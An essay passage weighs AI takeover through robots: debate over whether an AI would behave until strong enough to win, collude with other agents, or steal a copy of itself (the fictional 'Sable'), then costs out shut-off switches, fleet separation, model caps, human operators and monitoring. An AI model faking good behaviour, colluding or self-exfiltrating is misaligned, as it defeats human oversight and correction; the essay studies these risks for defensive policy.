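Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that people will have time to correct their mistakes because power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for instance, is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but it can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can observe problems and fix them. They have a commercial interest in this being true, since critics say their work will destroy the world, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives.

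Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the decisive test comes only when an AI is strong enough to win, because until then an AI that intends to take over has every reason to behave. They compare developing AI to raising dragons, which can roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but similarly notes that countries can go from peace to civil war quickly once the rebels see an opportunity.

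Barnett and colleagues' position is stronger for robots than for software, because a developer can copy a model in minutes, while building ten million humanoids would take years of visible construction. But counting robots shows only what an AI could do with them, not what it intends to do. Fixing faults in early robots would help only if the AI's hostility were one of the faults that appeared in them.

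Barnett and colleagues also object that the takeover argument can't be tested, because if an AI behaves well, its critics can say it is pretending. This is a fair objection to claims about the motives of future AI, and some of those who take the risk seriously partly agree. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their discussion somewhat speculative, note how little peer-reviewed work exists, and say that establishing the argument would ultimately require extensive empirical evidence.

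The stories also depend on many details working out in the AI's favor. Kraus points out that each obstacle Sable overcomes is also an opportunity to stop it. For example, better security at AI companies might have kept it from stealing a copy of itself. He also finds it implausible that nobody in the story suspects an AI.

The physical claims are easier to test than the claims about motives. People can measure how many robots exist, how many jobs still need a person and how quickly factories expand. Disproving the fastest forecasts would weaken any scenario that needs machines soon, but it wouldn't rule out a slower takeover.

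Kraus also suggests that other AI systems might help people resist. There could be billions of capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with each other instead. Kraus replies that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent collusion on that scale. A robot fleet run by several independent AI systems is safer only if those systems don't collude.

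### What could stop each scenario

No single measure covers all three scenarios. Five of the main options are:

| Measure | Scenario it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Local shut-off | Seizure | Extra hardware, staff on site, lost production |
| Separate control of fleets | Seizure | Less convenient updates, duplicated systems |
| Limits on how much one model can run | Seizure and handover | Poorer coordination, less capable robots |
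| Keeping people in essential jobs | Handover | Wages and slower growth |
| Monitoring large automated plants | Hidden construction | Inspections, exposure of secrets, difficult treaties |

**Local shut-off** is the most direct defence against seizure, but a power switch is not enough because some robots are dangerous when they stop. Vermeer and colleagues propose that every mobile robot should have a safe shutdown mode that prioritises avoiding people, then avoiding critical infrastructure, then going somewhere safe to wait for repair. They also want authorised people to have a secure link for steering robots away from danger, much as air traffic controllers direct pilots. Lee suggests that passengers in self-driving cars might have a manual override.

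Makers would have to design and test these functions for each type of robot, and every false alarm would interrupt work. Shutting robots off also does more harm as people come to depend on them. A company that stopped a few warehouse robots would lose some sales, but stopping the machines that grow and deliver a country's food could cause a famine. Shut-off is therefore much less useful late in a handover.

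**Separate control** limits how many machines an intruder can reach at once. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots should accept wireless signals only from authorised sources, and install software updates only when parked and plugged into an authorised charging station. The update rule would also stop a faulty update from taking effect mid-job. Lee goes further and thinks power plants, pipelines and other critical systems should run on separate networks controlled by workers on site.

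Owners would lose some of the convenience of managing everything from one screen, and a robot working far from its charging station would have to return there for an urgent security fix. These drawbacks seem minor for a power station, but they might remove much of the saving that made delivery robots attractive.

**Limits on one model** address another kind of concentration, in which fleets have separate passwords and networks but all run on copies of the same AI. Kokotajlo warns that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of one to three top models, about ten "minds" would decide almost everything. A regulator could cap the share of a country's robots or power stations that any one model may control.

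Vermeer and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which robots would use only narrow AI built for particular tasks. A general AI could help design that software, but it couldn't create or install a robot's controller without human authorisation and supervision. They also suggest leaving out any hands, sensors or computing power that a robot doesn't need for its job.

If general-purpose robots turned out to be useful, these limits would sacrifice much of their value, because adaptability is the main reason to buy one. A company might have to use a weaker model at half its sites, and robots from different suppliers might coordinate badly. But the limits would also make it harder for a person to misuse the robots. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that an AI that faithfully obeyed its owners could give a few people enough power to dominate everyone else.

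**Keeping people in essential jobs** would preserve AI's dependence on humans, which now deters an early attack. One reader of Understanding AI proposed banning robots dexterous enough to maintain the infrastructure that computers rely on. Another thought it would be enough to require that repair robots be controlled by an operator on site, not over the internet, with up to ten robots per operator.

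By a rough calculation, the operator rule would be affordable but would add significantly to the cost of using robots. An operator who costs $30 an hour and is shared between ten robots adds $3 an hour to the cost of each one. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would itself cost a little over $1 an hour, so supervision would cost more than twice as much as the machine. The total would still be far below the cost of a human worker, but a competitor in a country without the rule could undercut companies that had to follow it.

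For that reason, the reader who proposed the ban wanted a rule that countries could enforce on each other. It is hard to see whether a robot has a wireless connection, and easier to see whether it has humanlike hands. The same reader said the ban would have a "huge economic cost". It would also conflict directly with China's current policy.

The number of people matters too. Cotra points out that an AI could coerce or recruit a thousand people much more easily than a million. A rule that kept one technician at each of a few hundred plants would therefore protect much less than one that kept millions of people in the supply chain.

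**Monitoring** works best against secret construction, because large plants are hard to hide. In *AI 2027*, diplomats considering an arms-control treaty note that big data centres are "hard to miss" and that past nuclear treaties could be a starting point. Inspectors could also watch robot factories and check for unusual orders at the few companies that make precision gears.

Inspecting every robot would be much harder. Vermeer and colleagues expect inspections to be hard to scale to a great many robots. Inspections would also expose commercial and military secrets. Kokotajlo sees the same problem with AI chips, and wants more research on devices that could verify compliance with a treaty without revealing what else the chips are doing. Similar tools for factories would have to show what a plant was making and what was running it. Even then, an inspector could confirm that a factory was making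 the robots its owner had declared, but not that the AI in charge could be trusted with them.

The cheapest of these measures are worth taking even if no AI ever attacks, because, as Lee points out, terrorists and foreign governments will attack power plants and military drones anyway. The expensive measures are restrictions on what robots can do, and Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, that wouldn't harm a country's competitiveness. They recommend that a dedicated authority, like those that regulate aviation, decide case by case, with strict rules for military bases and light ones for robot vacuums. They want governments to start now, while it is still fairly cheap to change robot designs and before owners come to rely on the robots.
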